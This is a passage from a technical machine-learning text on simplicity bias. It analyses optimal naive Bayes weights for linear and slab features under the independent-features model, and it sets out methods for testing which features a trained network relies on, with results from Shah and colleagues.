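Suppose the two classes are equally common and there are three features, each of which predicts whether the label is positive or negative. The linear feature is right 95% of the time. The other two are 3-slabs that are right 90% of the time. A slab's value is −1 or +1, with equal probability, in 90% of positive examples, and 0 in 90% of negative examples. The features' errors are independent given the label.

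The linear feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94 for the label it indicates. Each slab contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give the same weights for combining the judgements of independent experts, a rule they attribute to Nitzan and Paroush (1982).

The two slabs together contribute 4.39, which is more than 2.94, so when any two features agree and the third disagrees, naive Bayes follows the two.

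| Readings | Share of examples | Net evidence for the prediction | Naive Bayes is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 77% | 7.34 | 99.9% |
| Linear and one slab against the other slab | 18% | 2.94 | 95% |
| Both slabs against linear | 5% | 1.45 | 81% |

Overall, naive Bayes is right on 98.1% of examples, and a classifier that uses only the linear feature is right on 95%. The two rules differ only in the last row, where both slabs disagree with the linear feature. On those examples, naive Bayes is right 81% of the time and the linear feature 19%. This 62-point difference on 5% of the data accounts for the whole 3.1-point gain.

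Accuracy does not show every feature that a classifier uses. A classifier that uses the linear feature and one slab predicts whatever the linear feature indicates, because the linear feature's weight of 2.94 is greater than the slab's 2.20. It is right 95% of the time, as it would be without the slab, but it is less confident when the two features conflict. With the best weights, the expected cross-entropy is 0.199 for the linear feature alone, 0.119 with one slab and 0.064 with both. Learning the first slab therefore lowers a network's loss, even though its accuracy does not improve until it learns the second.

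The class balance also matters. If more than 81% of the examples were positive, the log prior odds would exceed 1.45, and naive Bayes would predict +1 when the linear feature indicated a positive label, even if both slabs indicated a negative one.

### Counting a feature twice

Now suppose we add a copy of the linear feature as a fourth coordinate. The copy is wrong exactly when the original is wrong, so it adds no information. But if we add up the log-likelihood ratios as before, the linear feature counts twice, for a total of 5.89. This exceeds the 4.39 from the two slabs, so the rule always predicts the linear feature's label, and its accuracy falls from 98.1% back to 95%. When both slabs disagree with the linear feature, the rule gives the linear feature's label a probability of about 82%, although that label is right only 19% of the time.

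Langley and Sage (1994), in *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers*, describe the same problem. A duplicated attribute's probability is squared in the product, which gives the attribute twice the influence of the others. Their example is a class defined by the presence of at least two of three features. Naive Bayes learns this concept easily, but once a redundant copy of one feature is added, it always misclassifies one of the eight possible instances, however many examples it is trained on. If all eight are equally common, the duplicated feature exactly balances the other two when they both disagree with it. This happens in two instances with different correct labels, so any fixed rule for breaking the tie gets one of them wrong.

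To remedy this, Langley and Sage started with no attributes and added them one at a time, stopping when every further addition would lower accuracy on the training set. This version was clearly more accurate than ordinary naive Bayes on three datasets where they suspected redundancy (congressional votes, mushrooms and chess endgames) and about as good on three others. They also remark that naive Bayes performs well on many datasets whose attributes appear strongly dependent. Double counting changes a prediction only when the extra weight reverses the sign of the sum.

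Accidental dependence of this kind in the generator can give an experimenter the wrong benchmark. Someone who treated the four coordinates above as independent would calculate a best possible accuracy of 95%. They would then conclude that a network relying only on the linear feature was optimal, when it was actually 3.1 points below the best possible accuracy.

Learned weights can correct for some kinds of dependence. Terner and colleagues' method, Smart Bayes, fits a logistic regression to the log-likelihood ratios instead of giving each a weight of one. In the example with the copy, the weights on the two linear coordinates only need to add up to one. Terner and colleagues note that the best weight can be negative, as happened with Hermann and colleagues' correlated features. For Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix, Smart Bayes can recover the optimal rule exactly.

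### When one coordinate settles the label

If a coordinate determines the label, every value it takes is impossible in one of the classes, so its log-likelihood ratio is always plus or minus infinity. Finite evidence from other coordinates can't change the sum of the ratios. A classifier that uses only this coordinate is always right on the training distribution.

This happens in LMS-5, where a network that doesn't use the 49 slabs loses robustness but not accuracy. The linear coordinate comes within 0.1 of its threshold, so shifting it by slightly more than that can reverse a prediction. If the coordinate later stops predicting the label, accuracy falls to 50%, even though the slabs still contain all the information needed. Shah and colleagues add that such a network is overconfident, because its confidence stays high even when several complex features contradict the simple one.

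The formula does not determine whether naive Bayes would use all 50 coordinates. When the linear coordinate indicates one label and a slab coordinate indicates the other, the sum contains both plus and minus infinity, so it is undefined. These conflicts never occur in LMS-5 itself, only when an experimenter overwrites some of the coordinates to test which ones a network uses.

We can get a definite answer by adding a little noise. If every coordinate independently gives the wrong reading with probability ε, each has the weight ln[(1 − ε)/ε], and naive Bayes follows the majority. The 49 slabs therefore outweigh the linear coordinate however small ε is. But this depends on the noise being equal. If the linear coordinate had an error rate of ε² while the slabs kept ε, it would count for about two slabs when ε is small, and with an error rate of ε⁵⁰ it would outweigh all 49. An experimenter who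 says that a network should have used the slabs in noiseless data is therefore making an assumption about which coordinates might fail, and the training data cannot confirm it.

### Features that no single coordinate contains

The naive Bayes rule adds up one function per coordinate, so it cannot represent a feature that exists only in the combination of several coordinates. In the standard example, exclusive or (XOR), two independent bits are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The first bit is 1 in half of the positive examples and half of the negative examples, so its log-likelihood ratio is always zero. The same is true of the second bit. Naive Bayes applied to the separate bits therefore does no better than chance, although the pair determines the label.

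Parity generalises this to any number of bits, with a label that depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. If the bits are fair and independent, knowing all but one of them does not help predict the label.

Neither task fits the IFM, for the same reason that Chou and Hoang's parity task doesn't, so the optimality of naive Bayes doesn't extend to such data. Of the 16 possible rules on two binary coordinates, only XOR and its opposite can't be represented by a straight line. Peot points out that the share of rules with a linear boundary approaches zero as the number of binary coordinates grows, and therefore conjectures that naive models will do worse as the number of observations increases, unless there is good reason to believe that the observations are independent given the class.

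We can bring XOR back into the model by treating the pair of bits as a single coordinate with four possible values. Its log-likelihood ratio is then plus infinity for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and minus infinity for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Kononenko proposed a general version for real data in 1991. Cheng and Greiner (1999) describe it in *Comparing Bayesian Network Classifiers* as dividing the attributes into separate groups and assuming independence only between groups. According to Langley and Sage, his method made no difference on two medical datasets and helped slightly on two others.

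Estimation is harder with groups, because a group of k bits has 2ᵏ combinations, each with its own probability in each class. An experimenter who already knows the probabilities doesn't have to estimate them, and can combine a noisy linear coordinate with, say, a three-bit parity block that is right 90% of the time. The block has a weight of 2.20, the same as a slab with that predictivity. Shah and colleagues' images also fit this scheme, with the digit as one block and the photograph as the other, if digits and photographs are paired at random within each class. The pixels inside a block may depend on each other in any way, but the experimenter must replace the whole block when testing whether a network uses it.

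### Comparison with logistic regression

Naive Bayes is a generative method, so it models how the inputs arise in each class and derives the label probabilities from that model. Logistic regression is discriminative and fits the label probabilities directly. Logistic regression is a useful intermediate case between naive Bayes and a neural network because, like a network, it learns its weights from labelled examples without assuming independence.

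Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared naive Bayes with logistic regression for binary coordinates and for Gaussian coordinates whose variance is the same in both classes. In these cases, both methods give a linear rule. With unlimited data, logistic regression has an error no higher than that of naive Bayes, because it finds the best linear classifier and naive Bayes may not. However, with d coordinates, naive Bayes may need only on the order of log d examples to approach its own limiting error, while logistic regression needs on the order of d.

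Naive Bayes needs so few examples because it estimates each coordinate's probabilities separately. To get every estimate in both classes within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence, a standard bound requires about 1,700 examples per class for 50 binary coordinates and about 2,600 for 5,000. A hundred times as many coordinates therefore requires only about one and a half times as much data. Accurate estimates give accurate predictions only if the sum of the log-likelihood ratios is also rarely close to zero. Ng and Jordan show that this holds when the coordinates are independent given the label and a fixed share of them are informative.

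Their experiments on 15 datasets from a public repository mostly matched the theory. Naive Bayes tended to do better with little data, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it with more. The exceptions were mainly datasets that may have been too small for logistic regression to catch up. Their formal analysis assumed a version of logistic regression that minimises the number of training errors. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) treats the version people use in practice, which minimises the logistic loss, and bounds the excess loss after training on m examples by a multiple of √(d/m). This again implies that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to d.

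On IFM data with linear log-likelihood ratios, naive Bayes and logistic regression both converge to the optimal rule as the training set grows, but logistic regression needs more data. A network that does worse than naive Bayes on a small training set may therefore have too few examples, so a fair comparison should include a logistic regression trained on the same data.

Comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression only works if the log-likelihood ratios are linear. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison state that the two methods produce identical classifiers when the independence assumption is correct, but this is not true for slabs. In the worked example, logistic regression on the raw coordinates gives both symmetric slabs a weight of zero and reaches 95%, while naive Bayes reaches 98.1%. Naive Bayes also seemed to have the lower error in the long run in a simulation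 with Gaussian classes by Terner and colleagues. This is probably because the two classes had different variances, which naive Bayes can use and a linear rule cannot. For slab data, a better comparison is logistic regression with the log-likelihood ratios as its inputs.

The weights of a linear model also depend on how long we train it. For binary coordinates with values −1 and +1, the first step of gradient descent from zero gives each coordinate a weight proportional to 2p − 1, where p is its predictivity, rather than to the naive Bayes weight ln[p/(1 − p)]. Berend and Kontorovich study the 2p − 1 weights as a way to combine experts whose reliability is known only roughly, and note that these weights cannot exploit a single highly competent expert. For example, suppose one coordinate is right 99% of the time and three others 70%. The optimal weights are 4.60 and 0.85, so naive Bayes always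 follows the best coordinate and scores 99%. After one step the weights are in the ratio 0.98 to 0.40, so the three weaker coordinates can outvote the best one, and accuracy is 96.7%. Further training on enough data corrects this, but a model stopped early will rely too much on the weaker coordinates.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best rule can depend very little on the most predictive coordinate when many others are weakly predictive. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study such a dataset in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate equals y with probability p, for example 0.95. The other d coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1 and mean η·y, where η is small. All coordinates are independent given the label, so the dataset is an IFM.

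With 1,000 weak coordinates and η = 4/√d, which is one of the settings they analyse, η is about 0.13 and each weak coordinate alone is right only 55% of the time. The naive Bayes sum is

f*(x) = 2.94·x₁ + 0.253·(x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₁).

Together, the weak coordinates contribute an average of 32 in favour of the correct label, while the strong coordinate contributes at most 2.94. The weak coordinates alone predict the correct label more than 99.99% of the time, and adding the strong coordinate changes the prediction in fewer than one example in 5,000.

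Standard training gives a similar result. Tsipras and colleagues analyse a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. By symmetry, the best solution gives all the weak coordinates the same weight. To compare them with the strong coordinate, Tsipras and colleagues combine the weak ones into a single feature with variance 1 and require the squares of the two weights to add up to one. They prove that the combined feature has a weight of at least 0.71, so it counts for at least as much as the strong coordinate. On the same scale, the naive Bayes weights are 0.94 for the combined feature and 0.35 for the strong one. Logistic regression would match naive Bayes exactly with unlimited data, because f* is linear and minimises the expected cross-entropy.

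These results are for a linear classifier at the minimum of its loss, and they do not show which coordinates a neural network would use. They are also compatible with simplicity bias, because all the coordinates are linear and therefore equally simple, and the strong one is wrong in 5% of examples, so there is still a reason to use the others.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in real images by training a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. This broadly agrees with the theory, but neighbouring pixels are dependent within a class, so naive Bayes is not the optimal rule for these images and cannot be used to work out how large the weights should be. Tsipras and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the weights may come from chance correlations in the training set.

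Tsipras and colleagues mainly studied what happens when an adversary changes the inputs. If the adversary may move every coordinate by 2η, which is 0.25 in the example above, it can shift each weak coordinate's mean from η·y to −η·y. The weak coordinates then together indicate the wrong label, and the support vector machine's accuracy falls below 1%. They prove that no classifier can avoid the trade-off. For p = 0.95, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on normal data has at most 19% accuracy against this adversary. Training on the altered inputs produces a classifier that uses only the strong coordinate and is right 95% of the time, with or without the adversary.

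This appears to contradict the argument of Shah and colleagues and Morwani and colleagues that using more features makes a classifier more robust, but the two claims concern different kinds of change. If a few of the weak coordinates fail, the naive Bayes sum barely changes, whereas a classifier that relies on one coordinate fails if that coordinate does. But relying on 1,000 weak coordinates gives no protection if all of them shift slightly in the wrong direction at once.

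## Measuring which coordinates a trained network uses

We can test whether a trained network uses a coordinate by changing that coordinate in test examples and measuring how the output changes. We change the stored coordinates z and then apply the rotation R, so the network receives inputs in the form it trained on. The results apply only to that trained network, and we would need further training to find out whether it could have learned the coordinates it ignores.

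### Randomising coordinates

Shah and colleagues split the coordinates into a set S, usually the simplest feature, and the remaining coordinates, Sᶜ. To randomise S, they keep a test example's label and its values in Sᶜ, and copy the values in S from another example chosen at random, regardless of its label. The S-randomised accuracy is the network's accuracy on these altered examples. Replacing the values in Sᶜ instead gives the Sᶜ-randomised accuracy.

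They also compute the AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the logits rank positive examples above negative ones. For a given threshold, precision is the share of examples with logits above it that are positive, and recall is the share of positive examples with logits above it. The AUC is 1 if every positive example has a higher logit than every negative one. If the logits are unrelated to the label, the AUC equals the share of positive examples, which is 0.5 for balanced classes.

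A network that relies only on S and is invariant to Sᶜ produces the following pattern.

| Values replaced | Accuracy | AUC | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 50% | 0.5 | shuffled across the two classes |
| Sᶜ | unchanged | unchanged | almost identical |

In the first row, each logit depends only on the values in S, so shuffling those values moves the logit with them to an example that may have the other label.

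On IFM data with balanced classes, the two randomised accuracies are not separate pieces of evidence. Half of the replacement values come from an example with the same label. Since the coordinates are independent given the label, the result is an ordinary example, and the network is as accurate on it as usual. In the other half, S indicates one label and Sᶜ the other. Therefore

S-randomised accuracy = ½ · (standard accuracy) + ½ · (share of conflicts in which the network follows Sᶜ).

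Randomising Sᶜ creates the same conflicts, but following S counts as correct. The two randomised accuracies must therefore add up to the standard accuracy plus 50 percentage points. If they clearly do not, either the code has an error or the coordinates are dependent given the label. Any further evidence about the network must come from the AUC and the logits.

In the earlier example with three features, the linear feature is right 95% of the time and each of the two slabs is right 90% of the time.

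| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Linear feature randomised | Both slabs randomised | AUC before and after randomising the slabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear feature only | 95% | 50% | 95% | 0.93, 0.93 |
| Linear feature and one slab | 95% | 50% | 95% | 0.98, 0.93 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.1% | 90% | 58.1% | 0.99, 0.83 |

The first two classifiers have the same accuracy in every column, although one of them uses a slab. They differ in their AUC and logits. For the classifier with one slab, the logit has size 5.14 when the two features agree and 0.75 when they disagree. Randomising the slabs raises the share of examples with the smaller logit from 14% to 50%.

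The result also depends on how we draw the replacements. Shah and colleagues' definition takes all the values in S from the same example, and the table uses that definition. If we drew each slab from a different example, naive Bayes would score 72.5% instead of 58.1%, because the two slabs would less often both indicate the wrong label. The difference is greater with 49 slabs, because separately drawn slabs largely cancel out, while jointly drawn slabs all indicate the same label.

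Comparing the distribution of logits before and after randomising a coordinate can still miss dependence on that coordinate. Suppose a network's logit is 3y when some noise coordinate is positive and y when it is negative. Randomising the noise coordinate changes half of the logits but leaves their distribution the same. A safer measure is the change in each example's logit divided by that logit's original size. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* that raw output changes cannot reliably distinguish a complex model from a simple one with large outputs. For example, multiplying every logit by ten makes every change ten times as large without altering any prediction.

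### Retraining without the preferred feature

As in Shah and colleagues' control experiment described earlier, we retrain the network without its preferred coordinate to check whether it could have learned the ones it ignores.

Randomising and retraining can give very different answers, even for linear regression. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) derives the effect of shuffling feature j in a regression fitted by least squares. On average, the total squared error rises by

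2β_j² · Σ (x_ij − x̄_j)²,

where β_j is the feature's fitted weight, x_ij is its value in example i and x̄_j is its mean. This depends only on the weight and on the feature's spread. If we refit the regression without feature j, however, the other weights change to make up for whatever part of the feature they can predict, so the error may hardly rise. The paper's full title accordingly states that measuring a variable's importance "requires at least one more model".

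In the IFM, coordinates that predict the label can often replace each other. If a network trained on LMS-5 uses only the linear coordinate, randomising that coordinate lowers accuracy by 50 points, but retraining without it does not lower accuracy at all. These results show that the network did not use features it could have learned.

Several classifiers can fit the same data equally well, so reliance is a property of a particular network, not of the dataset. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes model class reliance, which measures a feature's importance across all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. On LMS-5, the importance of the linear coordinate ranges from 50 points, for a classifier that uses nothing else, to zero, for a perfect classifier that uses only a slab. An experimenter therefore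 has to train several networks from different random initial weights before claiming that a training procedure favours a coordinate.

### Conflict inputs

Randomised accuracy includes inputs whose features indicate different classes, but it does not show how much opposing evidence it takes to change the network's prediction. To measure this, we can build inputs in which the simple feature indicates one class and a chosen number of complex features indicate the other. We should record the logit as well as the predicted class to see whether the network becomes less confident as the opposing evidence grows.

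Suppose there are ten slabs, each right 90% of the time, and the linear feature is again right 95% of the time. We set the linear feature to indicate a positive label and switch the slabs from positive to negative one at a time. Naive Bayes predicts the negative label from the sixth slab on, when the slabs' net evidence of 4.39 exceeds the linear feature's 2.94. A network that changes its prediction only at the ninth slab gives the slabs too little weight, and one that never changes it may be ignoring them.

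We can also hold the slabs fixed and vary the linear coordinate. If this coordinate has a predictivity of 95% and is Gaussian with variance 1 in each class, its class means are ±1.64 and its log-likelihood ratio is 3.29 times its value. With one slab indicating a negative label, naive Bayes switches to the positive label when the coordinate exceeds 0.67. With two such slabs, it switches at 1.34. A network that ignores the slabs switches at the same value in both cases.

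Varying a coordinate can reveal dependence that does not show up when coordinates conflict at values from the data. Morwani and colleagues analyse a very wide network in the lazy regime, where the hidden units barely move from their initial weights. The linear coordinate is γ for positive examples and −γ for negative ones, and every other coordinate is ±1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. When γ is at least 7 and there are enough coordinates, the network follows the linear coordinate whenever it conflicts with the others at values from the data.

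But the proof also shows that the network's output depends on the slabs. For γ = 7, the prediction switches at a linear coordinate between 0 and 0.73 if the slab values come from a negative example, and between −6.6 and −5.0 if they come from a positive one. The slabs therefore move the switching point by at least 5, but never far enough to change the prediction when the linear coordinate is −7 or +7.

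Hermann and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a score. They evaluate a network on a grid of 30 by 30 combinations of the shortcut z_s and the core feature z_c, with each feature running from −3 to +3 times its class mean μ. With predictions ŷ of ±1, their reliance score is equivalent to

reliance = |average of ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ · sign(z_c)|.

The shortcut and the core feature have opposite signs at half of the grid points. If the network predicts their shared sign wherever they agree, the score is the fraction of conflicting points where it predicts the sign of the shortcut minus the fraction where it predicts the sign of the core feature. The score is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature.

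A network that scores zero can still be biased, because the optimal classifier's score may not be zero. Suppose the predictivities are 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the core feature, and the features are independent given the label. Naive Bayes is then optimal, and on a fine grid it follows the shortcut in about 33% of the conflicts, so its score is −0.35. Hermann and colleagues define the shortcut bias as the network's score minus the optimal classifier's. A network that follows each feature in half of the conflicts scores zero, so its shortcut bias would be 0.35.

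### The projection test

In the tests so far, the experimenter chooses which coordinates to change. Morwani and colleagues instead look for the directions a network uses, so their test also works on data without known features. They use a projection matrix P, which keeps the part of an input that lies in a chosen subspace and sets the rest to zero. The matrix P⊥ keeps only the part that P removes.

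In the version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a network f has low-dimensional simplicity bias (LD-SB) if some P meets three conditions:

1. The subspace has k dimensions, where k is much smaller than the input dimension d.
2. For two examples x(1) and x(2) drawn independently, f predicts the same label for the mixed input Px(1) + P⊥x(2) as for x(1), with probability at least 1 − ε₁.
3. A separate model g, trained on P⊥x and the labels, has an accuracy within ε₂ of f's.

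Here ε₁ and ε₂ are small numbers. For example, suppose P keeps only the first of three coordinates. Mixing (0.42, 0.77, −0.51) and (−0.88, −0.31, 0.05) then gives (0.42, −0.31, 0.05). With this P, mixing is the same as randomising every coordinate except the first.

An earlier version of the paper by Morwani and colleagues required the output on the mixed input to approximately equal the output on x(1), and required g only to have high accuracy. The later definition replaces these with measurable quantities, but its second condition applies only to the predicted label. The lazy network above therefore meets it with ε₁ = 0, even though the slabs move its switching point. The classifier that uses the linear feature and one slab does too, if P keeps the linear feature.

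This is a reason to report the logits too, as Morwani and colleagues do. They measure how far the mixed input's logits are from those of x(1), relative to the size of x(1)'s logits, and do the same for x(2). They also report how often the mixed input's predicted label differs from that of x(1) and from that of x(2). If the network depends only on the subspace, the mixed input should give nearly the same output as x(1). Its label should differ from that of x(2) about as often as the labels of two unrelated examples differ, which is half the time for two balanced classes and 90% of the time for ten.

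The same calculation affects how we interpret ε₁. With two balanced classes, only half of the pairs have different labels. If an accurate classifier changes its prediction on 5% of mixed inputs, all from pairs with different labels, then the directions outside the subspace determine its prediction for 10% of those pairs.

The third condition also misses an important case. In the noisy version of LMS-7, a network f that uses only the noisy linear coordinate is 95% accurate, while a network g trained on the remaining coordinates can reach 100%. Because the features it ignores are better than the one it uses, f fails the condition for any ε₂ below 5 points. Requiring only that g be no more than ε₂ less accurate than f would fix this.

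### Finding the subspace

Morwani and colleagues choose P according to how the network trains. In the rich regime, where the hidden features change substantially, they take P from the first layer's weight matrix. A singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the layer responds along it. P keeps the directions with the largest singular values. If the remaining singular values were all exactly zero, changing the input along their directions could not affect the network.

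After a finite amount of training, the other singular values are small but not zero. Morwani and colleagues therefore measure the matrix's effective rank. If p_i is the square of the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the squares, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. If one singular value accounts for 90% of the sum and 99 others share the remaining 10% equally, the effective rank is about 2.2.

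A low effective rank alone does not show that the network ignores the weaker directions, because the input may vary much more along them or later weights may amplify their effect. The mixed inputs directly test whether the network uses these directions.

In the lazy regime, the first layer keeps a high effective rank throughout training, so its singular directions do not identify a small subspace. Morwani and colleagues then keep the network fixed and search for a P of a chosen rank that minimises the average of

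L(f(Px), y) + λ · L(f(P⊥x), uniform),

where L is the cross-entropy loss, λ sets the balance between the two terms, and "uniform" is a target that gives every label the same probability. The search favours a subspace that lets the network predict the label, while the remaining directions leave it undecided.

On IFM data, the inputs Px in this search may not be neutral, because Px is zero in every removed coordinate and a zero in a 3-slab coordinate indicates the negative class. A mixed input avoids this problem by filling the removed directions with values from a real example. Since the search fits P to the training examples, the mixed inputs should come from examples the search did not use.

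To check the third condition, Morwani and colleagues train a second network on P⊥x, a procedure they call OrthoP (orthogonal projection). This is like retraining without the preferred coordinate, but it removes whatever directions the first network used. For IFM data that meet the conditions of their main theorem, they state that the first network depends only on the linear coordinate and the second only on the others. The two outputs are then independent given the label. They also use OrthoP to build ensembles for images, which a later section covers.

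### An optimal classifier that passes the test

The projection test counts directions, and a single direction can combine any number of coordinates. A linear classifier depends on the input only through one weighted sum. It therefore always meets the first two conditions with k = 1 and ε₁ = 0, even if it gives weight to every coordinate, and only the third condition can rule it out.

The following counterexample is our own calculation, not a published result. Take 200 Gaussian coordinates, independent given the label, with means of +0.5 for positive examples and −0.5 for negative ones. The first 100 have variance 1 and the other 100 have variance 4, and the classes are balanced. Each coordinate contributes 2μx/σ² to the naive Bayes sum, so

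f*(x) = (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀) + ¼ · (x₁₀₁ + … + x₂₀₀).

This rule is optimal and uses all 200 coordinates. Its weighted sum has a mean of 62.5 for positive examples and −62.5 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 11.2, so its accuracy is almost exactly 100%. Let P be the projection onto the direction of its weights. The mixed input Px(1) + P⊥x(2) has the same weighted sum as x(1), so the rule always makes the same prediction for both.

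To find how much information the remaining 199 directions contain, let A be the sum of the first 100 coordinates divided by 10, and B the same for the other 100. In positive examples both have mean 5, while their variances are 1 and 4. The naive Bayes rule is proportional to A + B/4, and the combination of A and B perpendicular to its weights is A − 4B. The other 198 directions compare coordinates within one group, so they have mean zero in both classes and contain no information about the label.

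The combination A − 4B has a mean of 5 − 20 = −15 in positive examples and +15 in negative ones, and its variance is 1 + 16 · 4 = 65. Its sign predicts the label correctly with probability Φ(15/√65) = Φ(1.86) ≈ 96.9%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The accuracy gap is therefore about 3 points. A classifier that uses every coordinate optimally thus meets the three conditions for LD-SB with k = 1, ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ ≈ 0.03.

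Requiring a smaller ε₂ would exclude this case, but adding coordinates shrinks the gap. With 400 coordinates in each group instead of 100, the remaining directions give 99.99% accuracy and the gap almost disappears. This result depends on the unequal variances. If all the variances were equal, the weights would point in the same direction as the class means, and the remaining directions would predict no better than chance.

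The problem in the counterexample arises when many coordinates have linear log-likelihood ratios, and an experimenter may not know whether real data meet this condition. The counterexample does not apply to datasets where all the evidence outside the preferred coordinate comes from symmetric slabs. The naive Bayes sum then contains a separate nonlinear function of each slab, so it depends on one direction for each informative coordinate, and a network that depends on only one direction cannot match it.

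On IFM data, writing the direction in the original coordinates resolves the ambiguity. A network that relies on one coordinate has a single large entry in this direction, while the naive Bayes rule above has 200 nonzero entries. The participation ratio, (Σw_i²)² / Σw_i⁴, measures how widely the entries w_i are spread. It is 1 for a single coordinate and about 112 for this rule.

We can also compare the classifier with the one trained on the remaining directions. If the two classifiers used separate coordinates, their outputs would be uncorrelated within each class. In the counterexample the correlation is 0.33, because both classifiers use all 200 coordinates but weight them differently.

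Randomising coordinates here shows which ones the network uses only if we look at the logits. If we randomise the 100 coordinates with variance 4, accuracy stays above 99.9%, but the average size of the logit falls from 62.5 to 37.5 in the half of the examples whose replacement values come from the other class. Randomising one coordinate at a time also has almost no effect on accuracy, so we need to randomise coordinates in groups when evidence is spread over many of them.

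### Inputs outside the training distribution

Randomised and mixed inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Borgonovo and colleagues object to shuffling features freely because it can create impossible records, such as retired children. The model must then extrapolate, which makes the importance scores unreliable. In LMS-5, every conflict between the linear coordinate and a slab is impossible under the training distribution. In Hermann and colleagues' grid, with predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the corners where the features conflict have at least one feature more than four standard deviations from its mean, whichever class we assume.

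Borgonovo and colleagues recommend replacement values that fit the example's other features. One of their methods converts each feature to a Gaussian scale, predicts it from the others, and shuffles only the prediction errors. In the IFM we can draw replacement values from their exact distribution given the coordinates we keep. We use naive Bayes to compute each label's probability given those coordinates, draw a label with those probabilities, and then draw the replacement values from that label's distribution.

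This keeps the inputs realistic, but it measures the information that a coordinate adds to the others, not whether the network uses it. In LMS-5, the slabs determine the label, so every realistic replacement for the linear coordinate has the correct sign. A network that uses only that coordinate would remain 100% accurate and appear not to depend on it. In the three-feature example, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the linear feature falls from 95% to 85% with realistic replacements, and to 50% with replacements that ignore the label. To find out which of several redundant coordinates a network uses, we have to replace each one independently of the others, even if this creates impossible inputs.

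No change is easier to interpret than a large change. Borgonovo and colleagues note that the average squared change in output under free replacement is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. A large change may partly reflect erratic behaviour far from the data. In noiseless datasets, naive Bayes has no definite answer for a conflict input, so the result shows which coordinate the network follows but cannot count as a mistake.

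If every coordinate has a little noise, conflicts also occur in ordinary test data. In the three-feature example, both slabs would disagree with the linear feature in about 500 of 10,000 test examples. That is enough to compare a network with naive Bayes without altering any input.

### Which tests to combine

Which tests we need depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The network does not use a coordinate | Each example's logit stays the same when we randomise the coordinate, alone and in groups |
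| The network neglects a coordinate it could have learned | The evidence above, plus high accuracy after retraining without the preferred feature |
| The network gives a coordinate too little weight | Its switching points differ from those of naive Bayes in the same conflicts |
| The network depends on few features | The projection test, plus a check of which coordinates make up the subspace |

The second claim also requires that naive Bayes give the neglected coordinate some weight. It does in the noisy version of LMS-5, but in LMS-5 itself, whether it does depends on the earlier assumption about which coordinates might fail.

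## Which features networks choose in controlled experiments

When every coordinate determines the label, a network may use only the simplest one. Shah and colleagues found this with two datasets, LMS-5, which has one linear coordinate and forty-nine 5-slabs, and MS-(5,7), which has one 5-slab and forty-nine 7-slabs. They trained three kinds of network and then randomised either the simplest coordinate or all the others.

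| Dataset | Network | AUC with the simplest coordinate randomised | AUC with all others randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | fully connected | 0.49–0.50 | 1.00 |
| LMS-5 | convolutional | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| LMS-5 | recurrent | 0.50–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | all three kinds | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The AUC depends only on the order of the logits, so it could stay at 1.00 even if the network became less confident. But the logits of a fully connected network with 100 hidden units also kept almost the same distribution after all the slabs were replaced. In a separate test that led to the same conclusion, Shah and colleagues searched for one small change that would reverse a network's predictions when added to every input. In LMS-5, 99.6% of this change fell on the linear coordinate, and in MS-(5,7), 99.9% fell on the 5-slab.

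Linearity and scale cannot explain the result for MS-(5,7), where no coordinate is linear and the slabs have nearly the same scale. The number of complex coordinates made no difference. The two AUCs were 0.51 and 1.00 when the data had one linear coordinate and one 7-slab, and 0.5 and 1.0 with 249 complex coordinates and a network of 2,000 hidden units. Shah and colleagues also tried four activation functions, dropout (which switches off random units during training), initial weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size, and two other optimisers, which the next section discusses. None of these changes made the networks use the slabs.

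The starting point did affect which features the network used when it already contained a slab feature. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on 7-slabs alone, then averaged its weights with those of a random network and continued training on data that included a linear coordinate. If the slab network contributed less than half of the average, the final network used only the linear coordinate. If it contributed more, the final network still depended somewhat on the slabs, but much less than before. Even a network that started entirely from the slab solution learned to use the linear coordinate too.

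### When the simple coordinate is less accurate

On noisy LMS-7, a network that uses only the linear coordinate can reach at most 95% accuracy, while a network that uses any one of the 7-slab coordinates can reach 100%. Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units on these data, and chose the best of the 180 training settings for each network.

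| Measurement | Range over the six networks |
|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 98.4–99.9% |
| Test accuracy | 94.0–94.9% |
| Accuracy with the noisy linear coordinate randomised | 49.7–49.8% |

The two randomised accuracies must add up to the standard accuracy plus 50 points, so randomising all the slabs would leave accuracy at about 94% to 95%. The networks relied only on the noisy linear coordinate.

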